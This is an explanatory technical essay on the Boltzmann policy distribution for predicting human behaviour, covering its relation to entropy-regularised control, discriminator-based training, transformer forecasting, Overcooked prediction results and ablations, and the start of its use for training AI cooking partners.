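*Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2015) also places a prior over policy parameters and uses β as an inverse temperature, for problems such as crossing a road network when bad weather has closed some roads. Its formula differs from the BPD's in a small but important way, because it takes the exponential of the reward a policy happened to receive, while the BPD uses the reward the policy receives on average.

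In the earlier example, a person chooses between a 20-minute walk and a bus that takes either 10 or 40 minutes. If the choice is between "always walk" and "always take the bus" over five mornings, with β = 0.2, the BPD gives the bus policy a probability of 0.007, because it averages the reward before taking the exponential. Taking the exponential first gives the bus policy a probability of 0.999, because the rare week of five fast buses outweighs everything else. van de Meent and colleagues avoid this problem in their search for good policies by updating the prior after every step, which they show is equivalent to climbing towards a higher expected reward. That remedy isn't available in a model of people, so the model has to average first.

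*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) is the work on planning that comes closest to the BPD. Tolpin sets the log-probability of a policy, up to a constant, equal to its expected return over a limited number of steps. He considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and gives them all equal prior probability. The resulting distribution is mathematically the BPD with β = 1 in the limit as α goes to 0.

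The main comparison is with *entropy-regularised control*, which looks for a single stochastic policy that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. The solution is the maximum-entropy policy, which Boltzmann rationality assumes people follow. This policy and the Boltzmann policy distribution give identical probabilities for a single decision, but they differ when a person can return to the same state.

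Tolpin shows this with a state that offers two actions. The good action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The worthless action gives no reward, then returns the person to the same state with probability ρ and otherwise ends the task. The two deterministic policies are to always take the worthless action, for a total reward of 0, or always take the good one, for a total reward of 1, so their weights are 1 and e. Under the policy posterior, the worthless action therefore has probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, whatever ρ is.

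For entropy-regularised control, let V be the softened value of the state. It satisfies

V = log(exp(ρV) + e),

and with x = exp(V) this becomes x = x^ρ + e. The probability of the worthless action is x^ρ / x. At ρ = 0 it is 0.27, as before. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.45. At ρ = 0.9 the solution is x ≈ 12.26, and the probability is about 0.78.

Two things push the number up. First, someone who will choose afresh next time loses little by wasting a turn, since he has a 90% chance of getting another. That alone would make the two actions nearly equal in value. Second, the bonus for randomness raises the value of returning to the state, so V is about 2.5 even though nobody can ever collect more than 1. By contrast, a person committed to the worthless action will waste every turn, and all of those wasted turns lower the probability of his policy under the policy posterior.

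The independence from ρ holds for deterministic policies, but not exactly for the BPD. A person who tosses a coin at each visit will soon take the good action, and at ρ = 0.9 he earns 0.91 on average. With β = 1 and α = 1, the BPD's first forecast for the worthless action rises from 0.42 at ρ = 0 to 0.46 at ρ = 0.9, which is still a much smaller change than under entropy-regularised control.

Tolpin found a similar contrast in slippery grid worlds. Entropy-regularised control often steered into the outer walls, which made its behaviour more random while losing little reward. The policy posterior largely avoided this, because someone who always walks into the same wall can leave it only by slipping. Predictions from Boltzmann rationality can therefore be wrong even before people have shown any habit, because they include a kind of dithering that few people would keep up.

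Tolpin's formula has no separate β, so the scale of the rewards serves the same purpose. In blackjack, his method lost an average of 0.19 per hand with the usual rewards and 0.12 when he multiplied them by 100, while perfect play loses 0.06. In a driving task with flat tyres, however, dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate from 47% to 57% on the easiest instance he reports. With the original rewards, the posterior was so sharply peaked that training gave poor and erratic results.

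To act, Tolpin averages over the policies and samples an action from the average at each step. This would defeat the purpose of the BPD, because the average is a single policy and its predictions don't depend on past actions. For the two-route commuter, it would give route A a probability of 0.20 every morning. That may not matter for planning, but an observer has to keep the separate policies and reweight them as the person acts.

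### What the model assumes

The modeller has to know the reward to calculate J, and may get it wrong. Tolpin and Dobkin criticise the Boltzmann formula with the example of a man who eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the others. If the reward ranks eggs above porridge, every bowl of porridge counts as an error, even though he would probably be less happy eating eggs every day. The BPD would predict his breakfasts well after a week or two, but would still class the porridge as suboptimal. An observer who is unsure of the goal has to infer it together with the policy.

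The model also assumes that the policy stays fixed for the whole episode, so the observer weighs an old morning as heavily as a recent one. Suppose the commuter takes A four times, discovers that B is quicker, and never takes A again. With α = 0.2 and k = 2, the forecast for A is 0.93 when he makes the discovery. It drops to 0.72 after one morning on B, 0.59 after two and 0.51 after three, and falls below the forecast for B only after the fourth.

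*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) directly models how behaviour changes with learning. Its learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), and the estimate approaches the true reward over time. A fixed policy is a more plausible simplification for a three-minute game between people who already know the rules than for a beginner's first week.

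A policy depends only on the present state, so it also can't represent people who respond to earlier events, for example by copying a partner who has just stepped aside. The modeller could add the recent past to the state, but this multiplies the number of states, and so the number of observations needed to learn a person's habit in each.

The BPD also assumes that people are near-optimal overall. A person can have a few habits that lose a lot of reward or many that lose little, but the prior gives almost no weight to the policy of someone who plays badly everywhere, and a few minutes of observation may not be enough to overcome that. Unlike Lerner's model, the BPD uses the same α and β in every situation, so any difference in skill between parts of a task must come from the random draw of the policy or from how much reward the errors lose.

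In Overcooked, a cook's return depends on a partner, so the model needs a further assumption. Laidlaw and Dragan treat the two cooks as one agent that picks two actions at every timestep, and they give both players the same draw from the distribution in each episode. Each simulated person therefore has a partner with the same habits, and the distribution weights those habits by the return the pair would earn together. A way of playing that works only if the other cook shares it can look nearly optimal by this measure, even if a real partner, human or AI, plays differently.

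## How can a distribution over all policies be computed?

For a commuter with two routes, a policy is a single number, and a computer can find the BPD by evaluating its density at a hundred values of that number. In a kitchen with six actions, a policy needs five numbers for each situation (the sixth is fixed because the probabilities add up to one). A grid with ten values per number has 10⁵ points for one situation and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand situations. The computer also can't handle each situation separately, because the return depends jointly on the actions taken in all of them.

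Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to produce policies in approximately the right proportions. Drawing policies at random from the base distribution and weighting each by exp(βJ) would be impractical, because almost no random cook delivers a soup, just as almost no policy succeeded in the earlier task with 20 situations.

### One network for many policies

The network takes the state s and a *latent vector* z, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It outputs the probability of each action:

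π(· | s) = f(s, z)

Each value of z selects one policy, and z stays the same for a whole episode.

For the commuter, z could be a single number. A fifth of all draws fall below −0.84, so a network that outputs route A below that value and route B above it represents a population in which one person in five walks route A. If the network also uses this number for the evening walk, morning and evening habits are linked, whereas using a second random number in the evening makes them independent. In this way, the network can represent nearly any pattern of links between situations. Image generators similarly use a list of random numbers to select one picture.

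For Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan use a z of 1,000 numbers. Feeding all of them into the network made training slow and unstable, so they added an attention mechanism. In each state, the network calculates ten sets of positive weights, each adding up to one, and uses them to form ten weighted averages of z. An average that weighted all 1,000 numbers equally would have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so it would hardly differ from one simulated person to the next. The network can produce more distinct people by putting most of the weight on a few numbers, which can be different in each state.

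### Return plus variety

Let q be the distribution of policies that the network currently produces. Laidlaw and Dragan measure its distance from the BPD with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

D(q ‖ BPD) = average over q of log(q(π) / BPD(π))

The density of the BPD is base(π) × exp(βJ(π)) / Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this gives

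D(q ‖ BPD) = D(q ‖ base) − β × (average return under q) + log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a kitchen, but it doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising

β × (average return under q) − D(q ‖ base).

The second term rewards variety. Laidlaw and Dragan first write it as the entropy of q. Because policies consist of continuous numbers, this entropy has to be measured relative to some initial weighting. If that weighting is the base distribution, the entropy equals −D(q ‖ base), apart from a constant.

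A small example shows how the two terms balance. Suppose people either always take A or always take B, the base distribution contains equal numbers of each, and always taking A lowers β times the return by 2. A population that always takes B loses no return but has no variety, so it scores −log 2, or −0.69. An equal mixture matches the base distribution but lowers the average of β times the return by 1, so it scores −1. The best score is −0.57, for a population in which 12% always take A, the same share as in the BPD.

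Developers of language models often solve the same problem when they train a model to earn a high reward while penalising its divergence from a reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to matching the distribution proportional to reference × exp(reward / temperature). That distribution is over texts, whereas the BPD is over policies.

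The divergence could also be taken in the other direction, as D(BPD ‖ q), but training would then need samples from the BPD, which are not available. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same reason why training methods for reasoning models avoid this direction.

### Estimating variety with a discriminator

Playing episodes gives an estimate of the average return, but estimating the entropy from samples is much harder. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that without assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed lower bound on entropy can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. By their formula, the bound from a million samples can be at most about 33 nats. If each cook in a population has one of six habits in each of 20 situations, all chosen independently and with equal probability, the entropy is already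 about 36 nats.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a method from Huszár (2017), in *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions*. They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn from the base distribution. It gives each policy a score d(π), and training minimises

(average over q of log(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) + (average over base of log(1 + eᵈ)).

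The loss is low when the network's policies have high scores and base policies have low ones. To find the best score for one particular policy, write q and b for its densities under the two distributions. Its contribution to the loss is q log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + b log(1 + eᵈ). Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

−q / (1 + eᵈ) + b eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ) = 0,

so eᵈ = q / b, and

d(π) = log(q(π) / base(π)).

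A policy that the network produces three times as often as the base distribution does should score log 3, or about 1.1. The average of these scores over the network's own policies is D(q ‖ base), which is the quantity the objective needs. The policy network can therefore maximise the average of

βJ(π) − d(π).

The score d(π) penalizes policies that the network produces too often and rewards those it produces too rarely. When q matches the BPD, βJ(π) − d(π) is the same for every policy, so the network cannot gain by producing more of one and fewer of another. In the example with 12% A-walkers, the scores are −1.43 for always A and 0.57 for always B, and βJ(π) − d(π) is −0.57 for both.

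The best discriminator depends on q, so changing the policy network also changes the score that each policy should get. Huszár proves that this second effect contributes nothing to the gradient. The extra term is the average over q of the gradient of log q, which equals the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so the term is zero. This holds only if the discriminator stays close to the best one as the policy network changes, so the two have to be trained together.

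A discriminator can't inspect a policy in every situation, so Laidlaw and Dragan give theirs a sequence of ten states and the actions taken in them. A small transformer, a network that can relate the items in a sequence to one another, turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers. A final layer then converts the average of these lists into a score.

They found that longer sequences made training unstable because the discriminator could too easily tell the two sources apart. This is a problem because training needs the ratio q / b, and a classifier can be right almost every time while estimating that ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and find that it appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20. In their simplest example, the classifier has only one parameter and 10,000 samples, but its estimate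 is still far off. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

The threshold is close to a rough estimate for Overcooked. If no situation recurs in a sequence, a random base policy is equally likely to take any of the six actions at each step. For the same states, the divergence between the two sets of actions is then at most 10 × log 6, or about 18, over 10 steps and 21.5 over 12 steps. Real sequences would rarely reach these limits, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

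Rhodes and colleagues solve the problem by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, estimating the ratio between each adjacent pair, and multiplying the results. For sequences of actions, an intermediate dataset could take some steps from one source and the rest from the other. This might allow a longer window, but the algorithm would then need several discriminators.

### Training and its cost

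Laidlaw and Dragan use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase the return. The simulated cooks play episodes, and PPO makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. Laidlaw and Dragan calculate a separate gradient for the discriminator's score by differentiating through the discriminator network.

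Because the BPD is in effect an infinite population, each batch of experience has to include many different simulated people. Each batch contained 100,000 timesteps, and the training command that Laidlaw and Dragan released with their code draws 250 values of z per batch. An episode lasts 400 timesteps, so each simulated pair plays one episode.

The return from a single episode is a noisy estimate of how good a policy is. Untrained agents also receive no reward until they deliver a soup, so Overcooked researchers usually add small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and phase them out during training. Laidlaw and Dragan phased them out over 20 million timesteps for the BPD, compared with 2.5 million for their other agents, because learning a whole distribution was slower. They also gave each of these rewards to both players, because one of the cooks in the Forced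 Coordination layout could otherwise receive none.

The main runs used the α of 0.2 and temperature of 0.1 given earlier. Higher temperatures were not workable, so the experiments could not explore populations that were much more careless. Training two competing networks also tends to be unstable, so Laidlaw and Dragan reduced the optimiser's momentum to 0.5 to give past gradients less influence on each update. They describe the method as somewhat more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning, but say it needed little further tuning.

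The paper lists 500 training iterations for each kitchen, or 50 million timesteps, which is about 87 days of play at normal speed. The example command in the code specifies 2,000 iterations, almost a year of play, with 25 processes running in parallel. By comparison, the human recordings for each kitchen contain about 18,000 timesteps. The method therefore replaces human data with computation, and it needs a simulator fast enough to run this many timesteps.

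Laidlaw and Dragan released the code as a Python package, with pretrained models and a notebook that applies the BPD to a new environment. The same program can compute a Boltzmann-rational policy by training a single policy without z or a discriminator and adding a bonus for the entropy of each action, weighted by the temperature of 0.1.

### Updating on a person's actions

Once the network is trained, the observer no longer has to search the space of policies. It only has to work out which values of z could have produced the person's actions:

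P(z | history) ∝ P(z) × f(a₁ | s₁, z) × … × f(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁, z)

A computer could evaluate this on a grid with two latent numbers, as in the apple-picking example, but not with 1,000, so Laidlaw and Dragan try two other approximations.

*Mean-field variational inference* approximates the posterior by giving each latent number its own normal distribution, independent of the others. For 1,000 numbers, this means finding 1,000 means and 1,000 standard deviations. The algorithm adjusts them to maximise

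(average log-probability of the observed actions) − D(approximate posterior ‖ prior).

The first term favours values of z that explain what the person did, and the second keeps the estimate near the prior when there is little evidence. Starting from scratch at every timestep would take a lot of computation, so Laidlaw and Dragan start from the previous estimate and improve it with a single gradient step. They still found the method slow.

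The independent normal distributions also fit some evidence poorly. If a detour could come from either a very low or a very high value of one latent number, the true posterior has two peaks, and a single normal distribution can only fit one peak or spread over the unlikely values between them. Huszár gives an example of two hidden causes that are independent until their joint effect is observed. A large effect means that at least one cause was probably large, so learning that one was small makes the other more likely to have been large. The mean-field method cannot represent this dependence.

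The alternative is to train a network to make the forecast directly. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies from the trained distribution, played an episode with each, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the current state and all earlier states and actions. At deployment, the transformer predicts the person's next action from their actions so far, without calculating a posterior over z.

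Ordinary prediction can replace Bayes' rule, and the earlier population, in which one commuter in five is an A-walker, shows why. Of 1,000 simulated commuters, about 260 take A on the first morning, and about 170 of these take it again on the second. A model that minimises cross-entropy learns to predict a second A after a first with probability 170 / 260, or 0.65, which matches Bayes' rule. The simulated data already reflect the Bayesian update because A-walkers are over-represented among commuters who started with A.

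*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result that the expected training loss equals the expected cross-entropy between the exact Bayesian forecast and the network's forecast. A sufficiently flexible network therefore minimizes the loss only by giving the exact forecast. The method needs only samples from the prior. In one test on a problem with no exact solution, the network was closer to the correct forecast than two standard methods and more than 200 times faster than either.

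The proof assumes perfect training, but Laidlaw and Dragan trained on 50,000 episodes. After a few dozen steps in a kitchen, probably no two episodes have the same history, so the transformer cannot count matching cases and has to generalise from similar ones. It may also have to handle longer histories than it saw in training, since the recorded human games are about three times as long as the episodes in most of the other experiments. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a transformer's estimates were very close to the exact Bayesian ones on sequences like those in training. On longer sequences, it behaved as if it raised the probability of the evidence to some power, which gives each observation more or less weight than Bayes' rule would.

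Such a transformer never outputs a posterior, but researchers can estimate the one its predictions imply. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) trains one on tosses of coins with unknown bias, which is the same problem as the two-route commuter with α = 1 and no reward. The researchers let the transformer continue a sequence with its own predictions for 450 tosses, and repeat this 1,000 times. The distribution of the share of heads across these continuations gives the implied posterior over the coin's bias, which they compare with the exact posterior. The same procedure applied to the BPD would show which habits the transformer's predictions imply for a cook.

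The transformer predicted real players better than variational inference did. But it inherits any errors in the network that generated its training episodes.

### What the approximation may lose

The trained network may leave out some ways of behaving. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) found that well-known types of image generators trained against a discriminator produced relatively few distinct images. A discriminator of limited size can fail to detect this, so the training objective can look nearly optimal even when much of the target distribution is missing. The paper's test is based on the birthday paradox. A group of 23 people has about an even chance of a shared birthday because there are only 365 days. Similarly, frequent near-duplicates in a small sample of images suggest that the generator can produce relatively few distinct ones. One could test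 a policy network the same way, by sampling policies from it and looking for near-identical ones.

The conditional policy network is flexible, so any such gaps probably come more from imperfect training, the discriminator or too small a z than from the direction of the KL divergence, which is often blamed. D(q ‖ BPD) heavily penalises policies that have almost no probability under the BPD, but penalises omitted policies much less. *Beyond Mode Collapse* takes the usual view that minimising this divergence makes a model concentrate on one solution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this depends on the model. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one of them, whereas a flexible model trained to the optimum covers both.

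When Laidlaw and Dragan reduced z from 1,000 numbers to 100, variational inference predicted real players less well, and AI partners trained with the distribution performed worse, but the transformer's predictions did not get worse. They then searched directly for the values of the 100 numbers that best fitted the human data, and even these predicted less well than the transformer. They are not sure why, but suggest that the transformer may be good at predicting behaviour unlike its training data. If so, its accuracy is weak evidence that the simulated population contains people like the real players.

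A habit can also be missing because the formula itself makes it very unlikely. At a temperature of 0.1, a policy that earns one more point in expected discounted return than another with the same base density is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable, and a soup is worth 20 points. The BPD may therefore exclude a habit that some people have if it lowers their return too much, and better training would not change that.

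The ten-step window causes a different kind of loss. The discriminator sees which actions a policy took but not their probabilities. If no situation recurs within the window, a population of cooks who each stick to their own independent habits looks the same as one cook who acts at random. α controls this difference, so it can affect training only through windows in which a situation recurs, for example because both cooks stand still while nothing is cooking. The network still learned some consistency, since a lower α made past actions more informative.

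A soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, so the discriminator's input never includes the same cook at the same stage of two successive soups. Because z is fixed, the network can still produce a cook who does the same thing both times, but the variety term doesn't measure whether cooks are as consistent over such intervals as the base distribution requires.

It also can't detect whether habits that appear far apart in time are independent. The network could use one latent number for both the route to the onions and the route to the serving area, and this link would be missed if no ten-step window included both. The result would differ from the BPD as defined, although such links might make it resemble real people more closely.

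Shortening the window can also lower, but never raise, the divergence that an ideal discriminator would measure, because two populations that differ over a whole game may look alike over ten steps. Training then penalises a lack of variety less than the formula requires, so the resulting cooks may be more alike and more competent than the chosen β implies. Laidlaw and Dragan do not measure these errors by comparing their approximation with an exact calculation on a small task.

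## How well does it predict what people do?

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the BPD's predictions on simulated people picking apples and on recordings of real people playing Overcooked. In the recorded games, it predicted the players' actions nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned network trained on other people's games, while Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. Both results depend heavily on how often the players did nothing.

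### Simulated apple pickers

In the apple-picking grid, the basket and the tree are in opposite corners with an obstacle between them. Each simulated person has a usual direction around it for the trip out and one for the trip back. Consistency is a number that measures how often the person keeps to these directions. At 1 they always do, and at 0.5 they pick a direction at random on every trip.

Laidlaw and Dragan compared the average cross-entropy of the BPD and Boltzmann rationality at consistencies from 0.5 to 1. As one would expect, the BPD did particularly well with the most consistent people, because it can learn a person's usual direction from their first few trips. But it also beat Boltzmann rationality at 0.5, where earlier trips don't help predict the next direction.

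The BPD predicted best there because the simulated people walk straight to the tree and straight back, whichever way they go. Boltzmann rationality gives them some probability of turning round at every step, and that probability doesn't fall however many direct trips they make. As they make these trips, the BPD shifts its probability towards policies that keep going.

Suppose the walk to the tree takes eight steps, and the person chooses a direction at only one of them. If they choose by tossing a coin, no model can average less than (log 2) / 8, or about 0.09 per step. If Boltzmann rationality also assigns a 5% chance to turning back at each of the other seven steps, its average is 0.13. Once the BPD has learned that this person doesn't turn back, its average is close to 0.09. If the person always chooses the same direction, the BPD's average approaches 0, while Boltzmann rationality stays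 at 0.13. The scores in the experiment were similar in size, roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

This test checks the algorithm more than it provides evidence about people. The simulated walkers fit the BPD's assumptions, since each follows a fixed policy and wastes no steps. With the tree and basket in opposite corners, neither way round seems to take many more steps than the other, so a walker's choice of direction is a habit but hardly a mistake.

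### Recorded games between people

The Overcooked recordings come from Carroll and colleagues, who recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded games that ended early or had very low scores, roughly below what one person could have earned alone. The cut-offs were 220 points in Cramped Room, 150 in Coordination Ring and 160 in Forced Coordination, or about 8 to 11 soups in three minutes. That left 16 games in each of the first two kitchens and 12 in the third. Both reward-based models assume that people are nearly optimal, so this filter removed the players these models were least likely to predict well.

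Laidlaw and Dragan trained the behaviour-cloned network on half of the games and tested every model on the other half, so the test set for each kitchen was only about eight two-player games (six in Forced Coordination). At each of about 1,200 timesteps, a model received the game so far and gave a probability for each of the player's six possible actions.

The paper shows the scores in bar charts without printed values, so only their order is clear. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality and a policy trained by self-play were no better than a random guess, which scores 1.79. The Boltzmann policy distribution came close to behaviour cloning when a transformer made the forecasts, and did worse with variational inference.

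Carroll and colleagues had already found that self-play agents predict people badly. When they scored several models on games between people and AI partners, behaviour cloning did much better than self-play on average. However, they say the behaviour-cloned agent was a very poor model of people in the Forced Coordination kitchen. If it also did poorly at predicting games between people there, nearly matching it in that kitchen is a modest achievement for the Boltzmann policy distribution.

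The clone could probably have been stronger in the other kitchens too. It uses only the present state, so it predicts what a typical player would do and cannot adjust to the individual. Laidlaw and Dragan also chose when to stop training it by its score when playing with itself, rather than by how well it predicted new games. In Cramped Room, they trained it on about eight games, repeated 500 times. A network trained for that long on so little data can become overconfident, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes severely. They did not report results for a clone with a memory of the player's earlier actions, which would be a fairer test of how useful the recordings are.

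The BPD was also at a disadvantage because its transformer learned from simulated games in which both cooks had the same habits. It could therefore learn to infer a player's habits from the partner's moves, but those inferences would be misleading in a game between two strangers.

Laidlaw and Dragan give one example from each of the three kitchens in which a player repeatedly returns to the same state and makes the same mistake. The BPD comes to predict the mistake, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting an action the player doesn't take. This is the most direct evidence that the method can learn a real person's errors, but Laidlaw and Dragan selected these examples and do not count how often players repeated a mistake. They also do not report whether the predictions were better in the third minute of a game than in the first, which would show how much the BPD gains from watching a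 player.

### Most of the recorded actions are pauses

More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, partly because the timesteps are short. At 400 timesteps a minute, each lasts 0.15 seconds, so someone who presses three keys a second still does nothing in more than half of them. Carroll and colleagues also noticed that people moved much more slowly than their planning agents predicted.

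A model of a player who wants points will predict few pauses, because most of them delay the soup. Suppose that players pause 60% of the time and that Boltzmann rationality gives a pause a probability of 5%. Each pause then scores 3.0, and pauses add 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8 to the average, which is already as bad as a random guess even if the model predicts every other action almost perfectly. A model that simply gave pauses a probability of 60% and split the remaining 40% equally among the other five actions would score 1.32.

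Laidlaw and Dragan therefore scored the models again without the pauses. They dropped every timestep at which the player stayed, removed "stay" from the forecasts and rescaled the other five probabilities. A random guess then scores log 5, or 1.61. Boltzmann rationality did better on this measure, but the BPD and behaviour cloning still outperformed it.

Boltzmann rationality is therefore no better than chance when all six actions are counted, but this result reflects pauses more than decisions. It also depends on the choice of β. With β at 0, the model gives every action the same probability and scores exactly 1.79, the same as chance, so a β fitted to the recordings could not do worse than chance on them. Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β this way, nor did they test a separate parameter for slowness, which would probably have helped more.

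Slowness could count as a systematic error, since a player who is slow in the first minute will probably be slow in the third. Predicting it is somewhat useful because an AI has to time its moves around its partner's. But it does not help the AI work out whether the partner is about to fetch an onion or a dish.

On the actions that remain, the BPD had about the same cross-entropy as behaviour cloning but slightly lower *accuracy*, the share of actions that a model ranked as most probable. The two measures can disagree because cross-entropy also depends on how much probability a model gave each action. Suppose one model gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 on eight occasions out of ten and 0.02 on the other two. Its accuracy is 80% and its cross-entropy is 0.96. Another gives the correct action 0.45 on seven occasions, when it ranks that action first, and 0.3 on the other three, when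 it ranks a different action first. Its accuracy is only 70%, but its cross-entropy is better, at 0.92.

Accuracy may matter more for an AI that has to commit to one guess about its partner's next move. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the difference could explain why AI partners trained with the BPD sometimes do worse than those trained with a clone.

None of the models was very accurate. In Coordination Ring, every model predicted fewer than 60% of actions, including pauses, correctly. If players paused there as often as they did overall, always predicting "stay" would have been right more than half the time.

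### What the ablations isolate

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The most informative ablation here removes the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan drew thousands of policies from the base distribution, without favouring those that earn more reward, and trained a transformer on the policies' play exactly as they had for the BPD.

The random policies predicted people's actions poorly when pauses were excluded. Across all actions, they came close to behaviour cloning and the BPD in both cross-entropy and accuracy, but largely because they repeatedly predicted "stay".

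The counting rule for a distribution without rewards suggests how a model with no information about the goal could learn to predict pauses. A pause often leaves the kitchen unchanged, so the player faces the same situation at the next timestep. With α at 0.2, two pauses in a row raise the predicted probability of a third to 0.69. The BPD can learn about pauses in the same way, so its score on all actions is weak evidence that it captures what players are trying to do.

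| Model | Uses the reward | Updates on the player | All actions | Pauses excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | No | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Boltzmann rationality | Yes | No | No better than a random guess | Better, but behind the BPD |
| Random policies | No | Yes | Close to the BPD | Poor |
| BPD (transformer) | Yes | Yes | Close to behaviour cloning | Close to behaviour cloning, with slightly lower accuracy |

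The last column is the best evidence for the BPD, which uses both the reward and updating and predicts deliberate actions better than the methods that use only one of them. The table does not show exactly how much the updating adds, though, because the BPD's predictions differ from Boltzmann rationality's even before any updating. Measuring that would require scoring the BPD without updating, using the average of its policies as a fixed forecast, and Laidlaw and Dragan do not report this.

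The paper tested whether updating is enough without any prior knowledge of how people might play. It trained a randomly initialised network during the test game, adjusting it after each action to make that action more probable. Like the BPD, this *online behaviour cloning* needs no earlier recordings, but it generally predicted less well than either the BPD or ordinary behaviour cloning, especially when it received the raw kitchen layout instead of hand-designed features. Three minutes of play is too little for a network to learn both the game and the player, whereas the BPD starts with a range of sensible ways to play and only has to identify which of them fits.

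With a transformer, α = 0.2 predicted players better than α = 1 in all three kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan take this as support for their assumption that people are consistent, but the result could reflect consistent mistakes, consistent slowness or a difference in skill. They scored both values on all actions, including pauses, and a model with a lower α learns faster about pauses as well as mistakes. Raising α without changing β also makes the simulated people less competent, as the two-route example showed.

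Finally, Laidlaw and Dragan checked whether other ways of imitating people would give a stronger baseline. Cloning from the raw layout did slightly worse than cloning with hand-designed features. They also tried *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains a policy until a discriminator can no longer distinguish its play from human play. It did about as well as ordinary cloning or slightly worse. None of these alternatives adapts to the individual player, so these results don't show how well a clone with a memory would do.

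### What "no human data" covers

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2022) describes the BPD as needing "little or no human data". Training in the Overcooked experiments needed none. According to the instructions Laidlaw and Dragan released with their code, human recordings are used only to evaluate the predictions. During a test game, the model does use the player's actions up to that point. Its networks take the raw layout as input, so it doesn't need the 64 hand-designed features that the clone uses.

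The BPD instead needs the reward and a simulator. Both are available for Overcooked, since the game's designers wrote the scoring rules. In the random-policy ablation, which removed the reward, the method could predict little except pauses. Where the reward is unknown, inferring it would usually require some data on human behaviour.

The BPD also saves less human data than it might seem. Laidlaw and Dragan write that behaviour cloning needs "vast amounts of human data", but the clone in this comparison learned from about eight games per kitchen, or about 24 minutes of play by pairs of people (about 18 minutes in Forced Coordination). To avoid collecting this data, the BPD needed at least 50 million simulated timesteps per kitchen. That is worthwhile when people are hard to recruit or the environment changes often, but less obviously so when the kitchen stays the same and people can be recruited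 online.

Human play also had some influence on the settings. Laidlaw and Dragan used recorded games to compare two values of α, two sizes of latent vector and two inference methods, and they rejected the smaller vector partly because it did not capture human behaviour well enough. Their choice of temperature, and part of their case for a low α, did not depend on human play. Choosing among so few options is unlikely to have inflated the results much. But someone who applies the BPD to a new task without recordings could not check this way whether the settings suit the people doing it.

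All the recordings also come from people playing with other people, whereas an AI partner has to predict someone who is playing with an AI. Carroll and colleagues saw people change their behaviour when they played with an AI. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept carrying soup along one route even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep out of the way. Because the BPD assumes a fixed policy, its predictions would be slow to adjust to such a change. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test its predictions on games with an AI.

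No one seems to have published an independent replication of these results or a test of the BPD's predictions on human recordings from another task. Repeating the original tests would take fairly little work because the code, trained models and recordings are public.

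## Does it make an AI a better partner?

Predicting people better makes an AI a better cooking partner only if the pair then delivers more soup. In 2019, before the BPD existed, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training with a model of people helps at all. They compared agents trained in three ways. The first learned by self-play. The second learned by population-based training, in which several agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third learned a best response to a behaviour-cloned model of people. They trained this agent with PPO, treating the clone as part of the environment, and gradually switched from self-play to play with the clone.

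Each agent then played games of 400 timesteps with the human proxy, a second clone made from the other half of the recordings. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their own kind, but with the proxy they struggled to match the first clone's score in the same role. The agent trained with the clone did much better. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with a person who went the other way until the person gave in. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter path when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

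Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training), but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to score well with an inflexible partner, which the proxy cannot do.

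They also found that an inaccurate model of the partner can harm cooperation. A planning program given the proxy's exact policy cooperated well with the proxy. The program got stuck in loops when it planned for the first clone but played with the proxy.

### A new partner in every episode

Laidlaw and Dragan use the same kind of training but replace the clone with the BPD. At the start of each episode, the computer draws one simulated cook to be the AI's partner until the episode ends. PPO then adjusts the AI's policy, π_R, to maximise

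average over π drawn from the BPD of J(π_R, π),

where J is the expected return of the pair. To train an agent for Boltzmann rationality, they use the maximum-entropy policy as the partner in every episode.

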